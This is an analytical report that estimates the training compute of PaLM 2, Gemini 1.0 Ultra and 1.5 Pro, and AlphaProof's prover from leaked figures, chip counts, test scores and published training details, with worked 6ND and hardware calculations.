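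Cost is a less convincing explanation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. Developers often far exceed that ratio because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Google advertised PaLM 2's low running costs, so if cost had determined the ratio, it would probably have been above 20.

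Another possibility is that 3.6 trillion tokens is the size of the text collection, and Google trained on it more than once. Two passes would make 7.2 trillion tokens, or 21 per parameter, and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The CNBC story may contain this kind of confusion about LaMDA, an earlier Google chatbot model. It gives 1.5 trillion training tokens, also from internal documents, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues list 168 billion. This ninefold difference is too large for rounding, so one figure may be the size of the collection and the other the number of tokens the model processed.

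If so, the estimate for PaLM 2 could be too high or too low, since Google may also have used only part of its collection. Google says PaLM 2 took more compute than PaLM. For that to be true, a model with 340 billion parameters must have processed more than 1.2 trillion tokens.

The parameter and token counts might also belong to different models. CNBC listed the four sizes of PaLM 2 but did not say which had 340 billion parameters, or whether Google trained all four on the same number of tokens. The parameter count presumably refers to the largest, because CNBC compared it with PaLM's 540 billion.

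This doesn't discredit the leak, because developers don't always follow the rule. For example, Nvidia trained Nemotron-4 340B, which has the same number of parameters as the leaked PaLM 2, on 9 trillion tokens, or 26 per parameter. That took 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 2.5 times the PaLM 2 estimate. Still, the ratio test suggests that if the leaked token count is wrong, it is more likely to be too low than too high.

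### Epoch AI's entry and the margin of error

Epoch AI lists PaLM 2 at 7.34 × 10^24 FLOP in its table *Compute-intensive models*, in a version whose newest entries date from February 2025. The notes show that Epoch AI put CNBC's two figures into the 6ND rule, so this is the same estimate and adds no independent support. The table also gives a dataset size of 2.7 trillion, but this counts words, which Epoch AI converted from tokens at three-quarters of a word per token. Putting 2.7 trillion into the 6ND rule would give 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is a quarter too low.

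The entry is graded "Likely", which gives a range of 7.3 × 10^23 to 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimation* says the grade describes the least certain of the compute, parameter and dataset figures, so the compute figure could be somewhat more certain than the grade implies. If Google's comparison is true, the bottom of the range is too low, because it is below PaLM's FLOP count. The table below shows how the estimate changes with the assumptions.

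| Assumption | Parameters | Tokens processed | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's statements only | under 540 billion | unknown | over 2.5 × 10^24 | over 1 |
| Leaked figures, one pass | 340 billion | 3.6 trillion | 7.3 × 10^24 | 2.9 |
| Leaked size, 20 tokens per parameter | 340 billion | 6.8 trillion | 1.4 × 10^25 | 5.5 |
| Leaked figures, two passes | 340 billion | 7.2 trillion | 1.5 × 10^25 | 5.8 |

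The second row is the best estimate because it is the only one that uses both reported numbers unchanged. An error of a factor of two seems quite possible, and if the estimate is too low by that much, PaLM 2 took more than 10^25 FLOP. The error could be much larger only if one of the leaked figures is badly wrong or PaLM 2 is a mixture of experts. Google withheld the architectural details, so outsiders can't rule out a mixture of experts. Even if it is one, with 3.6 trillion training tokens, at least 117 billion parameters would have to be active for PaLM 2 to have taken more compute than PaLM.

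Google does not appear to have confirmed or corrected the leaked figures since. In their 2025 paper, Singhal, Tu and colleagues named compute-optimal scaling as one of PaLM 2's main advances but gave no numbers for it. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, still describes PaLM 2's parameter count as undisclosed.

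## Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 1.5 Pro: estimates from chips and test scores

Outsiders have neither a parameter count nor a token count for the first large Gemini models, so they can't apply the 6ND rule as they can with the leaked figures for PaLM 2. They have to estimate compute from reported numbers of chips and from test scores. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5 × 10^25 FLOP for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 1.6 × 10^25 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The figure for Ultra is probably right to within a factor of two or three and, if anything, a little low. The figure for 1.5 Pro is less reliable and more likely to be too high.

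### What Google built on them

AlphaProof's pipeline used Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate about a million mathematical problems into formal language, a process that Google DeepMind (2024) outlined when it announced the system. Google's medical researchers also moved from PaLM 2 to Gemini. Saab, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, describe a family called Med-Gemini, whose four versions have four different base models:

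| Version | Base model | Purpose | Training compute of the base model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med-Gemini-L 1.0 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | difficult clinical reasoning, with web search | about 5 × 10^25 |
| Med-Gemini-M 1.0 | Gemini 1.0 Pro | summaries and referral letters | less than Ultra |
| Med-Gemini-M 1.5 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | images, video and long health records | about 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Med-Gemini-S 1.0 | Gemini 1.0 Nano | unfamiliar kinds of data, such as electrocardiograms | probably under 10^24 |

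"Med-Gemini" therefore has no single training compute figure. Med-Gemini-L 1.0 is the version to compare with Med-PaLM 2. It scored 91.1% on MedQA, 4.6 points higher than Med-PaLM 2. Some of that gain came from test-time compute. The model generates several lines of reasoning, and if the answer is still uncertain, it searches the web and tries again using the results.

The fine-tuning data for Med-Gemini-L included exam questions with reasoning the model had generated, and 260 long answers written by experts. This is far less text than pretraining uses, so almost all of the compute went into the base model, as with Med-PaLM. *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024) introduces three more fine-tuned versions, one for 2D images such as chest X-rays, one for 3D scans and one for genetic risk scores.

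### What Google disclosed

*Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on the first generation, describes training Ultra on "a large fleet" of TPU v4 chips in several data centres. The chips sit in pods of 4,096. Chips within a pod split the model's calculations between them, while different pods process different batches of data and then combine their results. Google could therefore enlarge the run by adding pods, so the total number of chips should be close to a multiple of 4,096. It would be slightly lower because Google kept a few blocks of 64 chips in each pod as spares.

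The report also gives Ultra's "goodput", the share of elapsed time spent on useful new training steps, as 97%. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) repeats that figure. Lost time therefore matters much less here than it did for PaLM. If Ultra ran at PaLM's normal utilisation of 46%, its average over the whole run would have been about 45%. But Google did not publish Ultra's utilisation in normal running, and its pods, which had to stay synchronised across several data centres, may well have run slower than PaLM's.

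Google did not give the number of pods, the length of the run, or Ultra's parameter and token counts. There are only hints about the length. Google finished pretraining the smaller Pro model "in a matter of weeks" with a fraction of Ultra's resources, which suggests that Ultra took longer. Google also expected a rare hardware fault, in which a chip silently gives a wrong answer, to affect training every week or two, which suggests a run longer than ten days.

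Nano is the only size with published parameter counts, 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion for its two versions. By the 6ND rule, the larger version would have needed about 5 trillion training tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP and 51 trillion to reach 10^24. Google trained its smaller models on far more tokens than is compute-optimal for their size, so 5 trillion is quite possible, but 51 trillion is hard to believe.

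Google also trained 1.5 Pro on TPU v4 pods in several data centres, and said that it took significantly less compute than 1.0 Ultra. 1.5 Pro is a mixture of experts, a design that Saab and colleagues call a "recent addition" to Gemini, so Ultra was presumably a dense model. Google did not publish 1.5 Pro's active or total parameter count, its token count or its training time.

### Ultra from its chips

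The missing chip count comes from press reports. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, reported that Google could have trained Ultra on two groups of seven pods, with 4,096 chips per pod, for a total of 57,344 chips. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google had amassed 77,000 TPU v4 chips for its work on Gemini.

Both numbers may be right. The 57,344 chips are supposed to have trained one model, while the 77,000 were for "the Gemini effort", which could include chips that trained Pro and Nano, ran experiments or served as spares. The 77,000 is therefore better read as an upper limit for Ultra. Google has confirmed neither number. In Epoch AI's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, Rahman (2024) says only that Ultra used more chips than the 16,384 that trained Llama 3.1 405B.

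The hardware method gives the following results at a peak speed of 275 × 10^12 FLOP/s per chip. The chip counts come from reports, but the number of training days and the utilisation are assumptions.

| Chips (reported) | Days (assumed) | Utilisation (assumed) | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57,344 | 60 | 30% | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 57,344 | 100 | 40% | 5.4 × 10^25 |
| 77,000 | 120 | 50% | 1.1 × 10^26 |

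The middle row, written out, is:

57,344 × (100 × 86,400) × (2.75 × 10^14) × 0.4 = 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 4.5. The length of the run accounts for a factor of 2, utilisation for 1.7 and the chip count for 1.3, so better information about the run's dates would narrow the estimate more than a better chip count.

The limited evidence about dates suggests that Gemini's training run lasted more than 60 days. In May 2023 Dylan Patel, the chief analyst at SemiAnalysis, told AIwire (2023) that Google was probably training Gemini on TPU v4. He guessed that it would take "a couple of months", but said this was partly speculation. In late August Patel and Nishball (2023) wrote in *Google Gemini Eats The World* that Google had already begun to train Gemini's successor. Google announced Gemini in December. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs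 of training frontier AI models*, allow 60 days between the end of a training run and publication, for testing the model and writing the paper.

If Ultra was in training by the end of May and finished 60 days before the announcement, the run lasted at least four months. If it had finished by the time Patel and Nishball wrote, the run may have lasted about three months. Both estimates are uncertain because the model Google was training in May could have been a smaller or earlier version.

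The 50% utilisation in the bottom row looks optimistic. Ultra would have needed higher utilisation than PaLM achieved in normal running, while using more than nine times as many chips and linking several data centres. At 40%, 77,000 chips would need 137 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, and 57,344 chips would need 183 days. Ultra could have passed 10^26 FLOP, but only with a long run or with nearly every chip Google had gathered for Gemini.

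An estimate below 10^25 operations is much harder to justify for Ultra. The 57,344 chips would have performed that many in 18 days at 40% utilisation, or 24 days at 30%. Even if SemiAnalysis's chip count were twice the true number, a run at 30% utilisation would have passed 10^25 in seven weeks.

Google's report contains one more clue, though nobody can use it yet. Google chose the number of tokens for its largest models by the approach of Hoffmann and colleagues. If Google kept to their ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter and Ultra is dense, then D = 20N, and the 6ND rule becomes:

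C = 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N^2

The middle estimate of 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP would then mean about 670 billion parameters and 13 trillion tokens. The low estimate would mean 450 billion and 9 trillion, and the high one 960 billion and 19 trillion. All of these are plausible for a model that Google described as a significant increase in scale over PaLM 2, so the rule doesn't help choose between them. If the parameter or token count leaks, outsiders could use the rule to work out the other and estimate compute without relying on chips. That estimate would only be as good as the rule, and Google's own experiments may have led it to a ratio other than 20 tokens per parameter.

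### Epoch AI's figure and its critics

Epoch AI combined a hardware estimate like this one with a second estimate from Ultra's test scores. For the hardware estimate, it used both reported chip counts, a training run of one to six months and utilisation of 40 to 60%, which gave a central estimate of about 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The range behind that number is very wide. The lowest inputs (57,344 chips for one month at 40%) give 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the highest (77,000 chips for six months at 60%) give 2.0 × 10^26. The central estimate is close to the geometric mean of these two figures, 5.7 × 10^25. Epoch AI's final figure of 5 × 10^25 is lower than its hardware estimate, so the estimate from test scores must have been below 5 × 10^25.

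A critic in an online forum found two problems with the calculation. The explanation in Epoch AI's notebook gives a training run of three to six months, but the code uses one to six. With three months as the minimum, the central estimate rises to about 10^26. The critic also thought the assumed utilisation of 40 to 60% was too high. That seems right, because Epoch AI itself describes 30 to 50% as typical, and PaLM's 46% is near the bottom of the assumed range.

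Correcting the first problem raises the estimate, and correcting the second lowers it. A run of three to six months at 30 to 50% utilisation gives a range of 3.7 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, with a midpoint of 7.8 × 10^25.

The critic reached nearly the same number, 8 × 10^25, using a different method. In June 2024 SemiAnalysis published a chart that placed Ultra at about 7 × 10^25. At 40% utilisation, 57,344 chips would take a little over four months to do that much computation. In four months, 77,000 chips would perform about 9 × 10^25 operations. The critic's number lies between this figure and SemiAnalysis's.

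This route is weaker than it looks because the four months come from the chart rather than from observation, and the critic could see only a dot on the chart, not the calculation behind it. The same chart put Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had not yet released, at about 5 × 10^25, roughly a third too high. If SemiAnalysis overestimated Ultra by the same proportion, the dot should have been at about 5.3 × 10^25.

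The summer before, Patel and Nishball of SemiAnalysis had predicted that Google would reach five times GPT-4's pretraining compute before the end of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so this would mean about 10^26 FLOP for Ultra. But Patel and Nishball were predicting how fast Google would expand, and a later SemiAnalysis chart has a lower figure. Epoch AI's estimates put Ultra's compute at only 2.4 times GPT-4's.

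Epoch AI has compared its figure for Ultra with the general growth in AI training compute. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020. If the compute of the largest model had grown fourfold a year after that, it would have reached 4 × 10^25 FLOP by December 2023, or 8 × 10^25 with fivefold growth. Epoch AI's figure and the critic's are both within that range.

I wouldn't put much weight on this.

The trend describes how much compute the largest models tended to use, and Ultra may not have been exactly on it. The growth rate is also uncertain. Using only models released before GPT-3, Epoch AI could have narrowed it only to between threefold and sevenfold a year, which would imply anywhere from 1.4 × 10^25 to 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2023.

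Cottier and colleagues estimate that training Ultra cost $30 million in hardware wear and energy, and that its cluster could draw about 35 megawatts. Neither figure is an independent check on Ultra's training compute, because they calculated the power from a number of chips and the cost from a number of chip-hours, and both numbers are guesses of the kind already described. They treat estimates of training chip-hours as accurate to within a factor of three. For an estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, that gives a range of 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26.

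These figures cover only the final training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model, including experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning, takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run, with a median of 2.2. For Ultra that would be 6 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, with a median of 1.1 × 10^26. Ultra could therefore have exceeded a cap of 10^26 FLOP on the whole project even if its final run stayed below that limit.

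### 1.5 Pro from its test scores

There is no reported chip count for Gemini 1.5 Pro, so Epoch AI's 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP comes from test scores alone. The method's average error, a factor of 2.2, and the top of its 90% interval, a factor of 5, give these ranges for 1.5 Pro:

- a factor of 2.2 either way: 7 × 10^24 to 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP
- a factor of 5 either way: 3 × 10^24 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP

The narrower range starts at the estimate for PaLM 2, and the wider one starts not far above PaLM. Both ranges include 10^25. The true figure is below 10^25 only if the estimate is at least 1.6 times too high, as three of the seven estimates in Epoch AI's check were. It is above 10^26 only if the estimate is more than six times too low, and none of the seven was too low by much more than a factor of two. Seven cases are too few to give real probabilities, but they suggest that 1.5 Pro could be on either side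 of 10^25 and is unlikely to be above 10^26.

The estimate may also be too high. Imputation overestimates the compute of any model that is more efficient than the reference models. Epoch AI thought 1.5 Pro was probably more efficient than Llama 3, which set the minimum for the reference models, so Epoch's correction for better algorithms may be too small.

The mixture-of-experts design makes this more likely, because such a model can store a lot of knowledge in parameters that it doesn't use for most tokens. If the estimate is as far off as the one for DeepSeek-V2, also a mixture of experts, the true figure for 1.5 Pro is 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V2 shows that an error this large is possible, but it is only one model, from a developer known for using compute efficiently, so it doesn't establish the size of the error for 1.5 Pro.

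Distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", would have a similar effect. Ordinary text shows the student only which token came next, but the teacher also supplies a probability for every possible next token. The student therefore learns more from each token and scores higher than its own training compute would predict. Google distilled Nano from larger Gemini models but has not said whether it distilled 1.5 Pro. If it did, the estimate is too high for 1.5 Pro's own training run. A rule that also counted the teacher's compute would give a much higher total, possibly including all of Ultra's.

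However, these scores could also lead to an underestimate of 1.5 Pro's compute, because some of its training would hardly affect them. Google trained Gemini on images, audio and video as well as text, and 1.5 Pro can take in millions of tokens at once. Tests such as MMLU and GPQA consist of short written questions, so they barely measure those abilities. Training on long texts may have added only a modest amount of compute, as it did for Llama 3.1 405B. Nobody outside Google knows how much of the training was on images, audio and video.

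The hardware does little to narrow the estimate. At 40% utilisation, 57,344 TPU v4 chips would perform 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, so Google could easily have completed a run of that size or one several times larger.

Google's comparison with Ultra is more helpful because it gives an upper limit. If Ultra took 5 × 10^25 FLOP and 1.5 Pro took significantly less, the top of the wider range is too high. That leaves a range from about 3 × 10^24 to somewhat under 5 × 10^25 FLOP, with 10^25 near the middle on a log scale.

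## AlphaProof: a small prover trained with help from Gemini

AlphaProof's prover, the network that finds its proofs, is a separate model from Gemini. It has 3 billion parameters, 180 times fewer than PaLM, and Google trained it from scratch. Its first stage of training took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The reinforcement learning that followed took several times more, probably around 10^24 FLOP. Google used Gemini mainly to write the problems that the prover was trained on.

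### Two models that are easy to confuse

Many short descriptions treat the prover and Gemini as one model. VIPS's *DeepMind AlphaProof*, a page on a college's teaching site, calls the system a Gemini-based language model fine-tuned to write formal proofs. The mistake is understandable, because Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced AlphaProof as "a pre-trained language model" joined to a learning algorithm, then mentioned a fine-tuned Gemini model two paragraphs later. It didn't give the size of either model.

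*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* in November 2025, describes the whole system. The prover is an encoder-decoder that Google pretrained on code and mathematical text. Gemini translated problems into Lean for training, guessed answers at the 2024 Olympiad, and wrote practice variants of problems the prover could not solve. The translator and the answer-guesser were both Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the best estimate of that model's training compute is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The paper calls the model that wrote the variants only "Gemini", though it cites Google's report on Gemini 1.5.

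### How the prover searches for a proof

A proof in Lean is usually a series of tactics, short commands that each change what remains to be proved. After every tactic, Lean displays the known facts and the remaining goals. AlphaProof's encoder reads this display as text, and its decoder then writes six candidate tactics. A small extra output estimates how many more steps the proof needs.

Most candidates lead nowhere, so the network works inside a tree search adapted from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. Each point in the tree is a state of the proof and each branch is a tactic. At an ordinary branching point, the search follows the tactic with the highest score:

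score = Q + c × P × √(visits to all tactics here) ÷ (visits to this tactic + 1)

Q is higher when the proof looks closer to completion. With the published setting of 0.99, a tactic that seems to leave ten steps has a Q of 0.99^9, or 0.91, while one that seems to leave fifty has a Q of 0.99^49, or 0.61. P reflects how likely the network was to propose the tactic, and c sets the weight of the second term. That term shrinks each time the search tries the tactic, which steers the search toward branches it has explored less.

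When the search reaches a new state, the network proposes six tactics, and Lean tries them all and discards the invalid ones. This cycle is one simulation. If a tactic splits a goal into several parts, the search favours the part that looks hardest, since the proof needs every part. Lean checks the finished proof independently, so a bad guess by the network can waste time without producing a false theorem.

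### One million problems become 80 million

The prover needed a huge supply of statements to prove because mathematics has no single starting position, unlike chess, which AlphaZero could practise by playing itself from the opening position. People had written far too few such statements in Lean.

Hubert and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate math problems from ordinary language into Lean. Experts first translated about 2,500 problems by hand and wrote out their reasoning for about 50. The public version of Gemini 1.5 Pro generated similar reasoning for the others, which produced about 7,000 training examples. The fine-tuned model then translated problems for which the team already had a correct Lean version, and a low-compute version of AlphaProof tried to prove that each translation was equivalent to the correct version. The team added the translations that passed to the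 training set, which grew to about 70,000 examples.

Even if every example were 2,048 tokens long, one pass would be only 143 million tokens, which is negligible next to Gemini's pretraining.

The translator was still unreliable. Its first attempt was right for 60% of a set of 50 Olympiad problems, with 81% in algebra but only 33% in combinatorics. A wrong translation could still help train the prover, because it is usually a definite mathematical statement that the prover can learn from by proving or disproving it. The team also wanted several different translations of each problem, and translated the whole collection again whenever the translator improved. This turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements.

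### Practising on the statements

Before attempting any of the problems, the prover learned basic Lean from about 300,000 steps in human proofs from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

During the main training, a program called the matchmaker assigned statements to the prover and chose at random whether it should try to prove or disprove each one. Each statement started with a budget of 250 simulations, and each failure raised the budget for the next attempt by 17%, up to a cap of 16,000. The matchmaker favoured statements that were new or that the prover solved only some of the time. It rarely assigned statements the prover had proved twelve times in a row and never reassigned those the prover had disproved.

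The prover learned only from its successful attempts, which were proofs and disproofs. These supplied 90% of the examples used to update its network, and Mathlib supplied the other 10%. Each tactic in a proof lowered the score by one point, so the prover learned to prefer short proofs.

By the end of training, the prover could solve about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 simulations each. Earlier versions did not reach that level even with far more search. The reduction in search therefore offset some of the compute Google used for training.

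### Pretraining: 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP

The main text of the paper says that pretraining used about 300 billion tokens. Anyone who stopped reading there and applied the 6ND rule would get:

6 × (3 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^11) = 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP

This is about 24 times too low, because 300 billion is the size of the collection and the prover went through it roughly 50 times. The supplement by Hubert and colleagues lists 3 million training steps of 4,096 examples, with 1,024 tokens for the encoder and 256 for the decoder in each example:

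- encoder: (3 × 10^6) × 4,096 × 1,024 = 1.26 × 10^13 tokens
- decoder: (3 × 10^6) × 4,096 × 256 = 3.1 × 10^12 tokens

Together that is 15.7 trillion tokens, or 52 passes. It agrees with the paper's own rounded figures of 12 trillion and 3 trillion.

The encoder's parameters process only encoder tokens and the decoder's process mostly decoder tokens, so we need separate parameter counts for the two. The paper gives only the total, but the supplement has enough architectural detail to work out each count. Each layer has 16 attention heads of size 128, which normally means a width of 16 × 128 = 2,048. A square weight matrix of that width has 2,048 × 2,048, or 4.19 million, parameters.

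An encoder layer has four such grids for attention. It also has a feed-forward part that expands the list of numbers sixfold and then shrinks it back, which takes another twelve. A decoder layer has the same sixteen plus four more, for a second attention mechanism that looks at the encoder's output. The two halves are therefore:

- encoder: 18 layers × 16 × 4.19 million = 1.2 billion parameters
- decoder: 24 layers × 20 × 4.19 million = 2.0 billion parameters

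The sum of 3.2 billion fits the published "3B". This supports the assumed layout with two feed-forward grids, since a common alternative with three would give 4.3 billion.

The 6ND rule can now be applied to each half:

- encoder: 6 × (1.21 × 10^9) × (1.26 × 10^13) = 9.1 × 10^22 FLOP
- decoder: 6 × (2.01 × 10^9) × (3.1 × 10^12) = 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP

The total is 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting 6 FLOP per parameter per token for all 3 billion parameters and all 15.7 trillion tokens would give 2.8 × 10^23, about twice as much.

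The simple count omits some of the attention computation. It also assumes that the decoder's second attention mechanism processes only decoder tokens, but part of it processes the longer encoder text as well. Correcting for both brings the total to about 1.5 × 10^23. Details such as the vocabulary could change the total slightly, but it is still the best-documented figure for any model in this report after PaLM.

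Fine-tuning on Mathlib added almost nothing to the training compute. It took 500 steps of 4,096 examples each, or at most about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP if every example filled 1,024 encoder tokens and 64 decoder tokens.

### Reinforcement learning: probably about 10^24 FLOP

For the main reinforcement learning run, Hubert and colleagues give chip time: about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 chips for 20 days. The chips were TPU v6e, a much newer generation than the v4 chips that trained PaLM. The paper doesn't state their speed, so the calculations here use 918 × 10^12 FLOP/s, the usual specification for 16-bit numbers. At full speed, the run would have performed:

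80,000 × 86,400 × (9.18 × 10^14) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Utilisation is harder to guess than for an ordinary training run because most of the work here is search. Generating tactics one token at a time and waiting for Lean to check them both tend to leave the chips idle. Assuming 10 to 40% utilisation gives 6.3 × 10^23 to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Utilisation could also be below 10%, since U-PaLM's short training run reached only about 7% without any search.

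The part of the run that changed the network's parameters was small. It consisted of 1 million steps of 4,096 examples. With the same generous lengths as for the Mathlib stage, each example takes about 8.2 × 10^12 FLOP:

(1 × 10^6) × 4,096 × (8.2 × 10^12) = 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP

That is only 1 to 5% of the estimate for the whole run. Nearly all of the rest went to generating experience by searching for proofs to learn from.

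The published search settings allow a rough check on that larger part. In one simulation, the encoder reads the state once and the decoder writes six tactics. These are forward passes only, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. If the state fills 1,024 tokens and each tactic fills 64, a simulation takes:

2 × (1.21 × 10^9) × 1,024 + 2 × (2.01 × 10^9) × 6 × 64 = 4.0 × 10^12 FLOP

A first attempt of 250 simulations therefore takes at most about 10^15 FLOP, and a first attempt at all 80 million statements about 8 × 10^22. If the prover has not solved a statement in eight attempts, the matchmaker lowers its priority. Because the budget grows by 17% after each failure, eight failed attempts add up to about 3,700 simulations. If the prover had failed eight times on every statement, the search would have taken about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

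The real figure could be higher, because the prover sometimes went back to statements it had failed on many times, with budgets of up to 16,000 simulations. But it is more likely to be lower, because the prover settled most of the statements, often well before its budget ran out, and most tactics are much shorter than 64 tokens (human-written ones in Mathlib average about 17). The check therefore supports the lower half of the range from chip time, so 10^24 is a better central figure than the 2.5 × 10^24 implied by 40% utilisation.

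AlphaProof's later training took roughly five to twenty times as much compute as its pretraining, whereas for most of the models in this report the compute used in later training is negligible. The two stages together took between 7.6 × 10^23 and 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so AlphaProof, with 3 billion parameters, may have taken as much compute as PaLM, which has 540 billion.

### The cost of the translations

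Translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU-days over the whole project, more than the main training run. That is an average of 108 seconds on one chip for each statement in the final collection. Some of that time may have been spent running AlphaProof, which the team used to check translations.

The paper names the chip used for the main run but not the one used for the translations. At 10 to 40% utilisation, the translations took 7.9 × 10^23 to 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP if the team used v6e chips, as in the main run, or 2.4 × 10^23 to 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP if it used the older v4 chips.

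| Stage | Published chip time | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the prover | none | 1.3 × 10^23 | tokens and architecture |
| Fine-tuning on Mathlib | 10 TPU-days | at most 1.7 × 10^19 | training steps |
| Translating problems with Gemini | 100,000 TPU-days | 2.4 × 10^23 to 3.2 × 10^24 | chip time, chip type unknown |
| Main reinforcement learning | 80,000 TPU-days | 6.3 × 10^23 to 2.5 × 10^24 | chip time |

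The second row shows why the estimates in the last two may be too high. Ten TPU-days on v6e chips at full speed would be 7.9 × 10^20 FLOP, nearly 50 times the ceiling from counting steps. Either the chips were idle most of the time or the ten days included other work. The same could be true of the 180,000 TPU-days below it, though to a lesser degree, since large runs are normally more efficient than small ones.

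None of this includes the pretraining of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Nearly all of the translation work was running a finished model, and a limit on training compute might or might not count that work.

### Training again for a single problem

When the prover can't solve a problem even after hours of search, AlphaProof uses test-time reinforcement learning, which repeats the main training on a small scale, focused on that problem.

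Gemini starts by writing variants of the target problem in Lean: simpler cases, generalisations, possible intermediate steps, and analogous problems. It works from a set of 791 example pairs and uses the most promising variants to generate more, for up to 15 rounds, producing several hundred thousand in total. A copy of the prover then trains on these variants and the target together, updating its parameters as it learns. If it solves the target, it has by then become specialised in that problem.

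Hubert and colleagues measured the benefit on 258 past Olympiad problems and 189 problems from the Putnam, a difficult competition for American and Canadian undergraduates. They had kept both sets out of training. The compute column below assumes v6e chips at 10 to 40% utilisation.

| Budget per problem | Method | Compute per problem (FLOP) | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
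| 2 TPU-minutes | search | 1.1 × 10^16 to 4.4 × 10^16 | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | search | 4.0 × 10^18 to 1.6 × 10^19 | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | test-time training | 4.0 × 10^20 to 1.6 × 10^21 | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | test-time training | 4.0 × 10^21 to 1.6 × 10^22 | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Increasing compute a thousandfold, from 12 hours of search to 500 days of test-time training, raised the solve rate by 14.6 percentage points on the Olympiad set and 16.7 on the Putnam set. The last tenfold increase, from 50 days to 500, added 10.6 points on the Putnam set but only 4.4 on the Olympiad set. AlphaProof was weakest in combinatorics throughout. From the smallest compute budget to the largest, a 360,000-fold increase, its solve rate on Olympiad problems rose from 11.2% to 20.3% in combinatorics and from 38.6% to 75.7% in number theory.

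The test-time training budgets are averages over a whole set of problems, so 500 TPU-days for each of 258 problems means 129,000 TPU-days in total. Google used more chip time on test-time training for this evaluation than on the main reinforcement learning run. It's unclear whether the figure includes the time Gemini took to write the variants.

Although this is test-time compute, it updates the network's parameters in the same way as training does.

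### What Gemini did at the 2024 Olympiad

In July 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. No AI system had reached medal level before.

For the official attempt that week, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. In a side experiment, the translator got three of the five right.

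Four of the five problems asked for an answer as well as a proof (for example, "find all functions such that..."). Lean needs a definite statement to prove, so the team first had the public Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could also run Python code, guess the answers. It generated 500 candidates, and the correct answer was always among them. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6, the hardest in the competition.

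AlphaProof proved Problems 1, 2 and 6, with two to three days of test-time training for each. Hubert and colleagues do not say how many chips this training used, so those days can't be converted to FLOP. The team also used an earlier version in the competition, trained by a "similar" method, so the budgets in the 2025 paper may not apply to it exactly.

### Later systems with the AlphaProof name

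The prover itself seems to have changed little since. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which introduces a collection of open problems written in Lean, tested a "slightly updated version" that still had 3 billion parameters.

The newer systems use Gemini for much more of the work. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, by Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, presented AlphaProof Nexus in May 2026. Its agents plan and write proofs using Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they can call the old prover, AlphaProof, as a tool. The cheaper Gemini 3.0 Flash ranks their attempts. For one problem, the Gemini agent wrote an outline with four gaps, and AlphaProof filled three of them in ten minutes. The agent then broke the fourth into smaller steps, and AlphaProof proved everything in under three minutes.

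Nexus solved 9 of the 353 open problems it tried from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each. *KI in der Mathematik* (Schmitt, Thom and Nikolaus, 2026) says that *Science* published the study in October.

The prover may no longer be essential. Tsoukalas and colleagues reran the nine solved problems with a basic agent that had only Gemini and Lean. It solved all nine, though at a higher cost on the harder ones. They had picked those nine because the full system could solve them, so the test doesn't show how the two systems would compare on new problems. But the basic agent's success does mean that the training compute behind these results is mostly that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the figures for the 3-billion-parameter prover are almost no help in estimating it.

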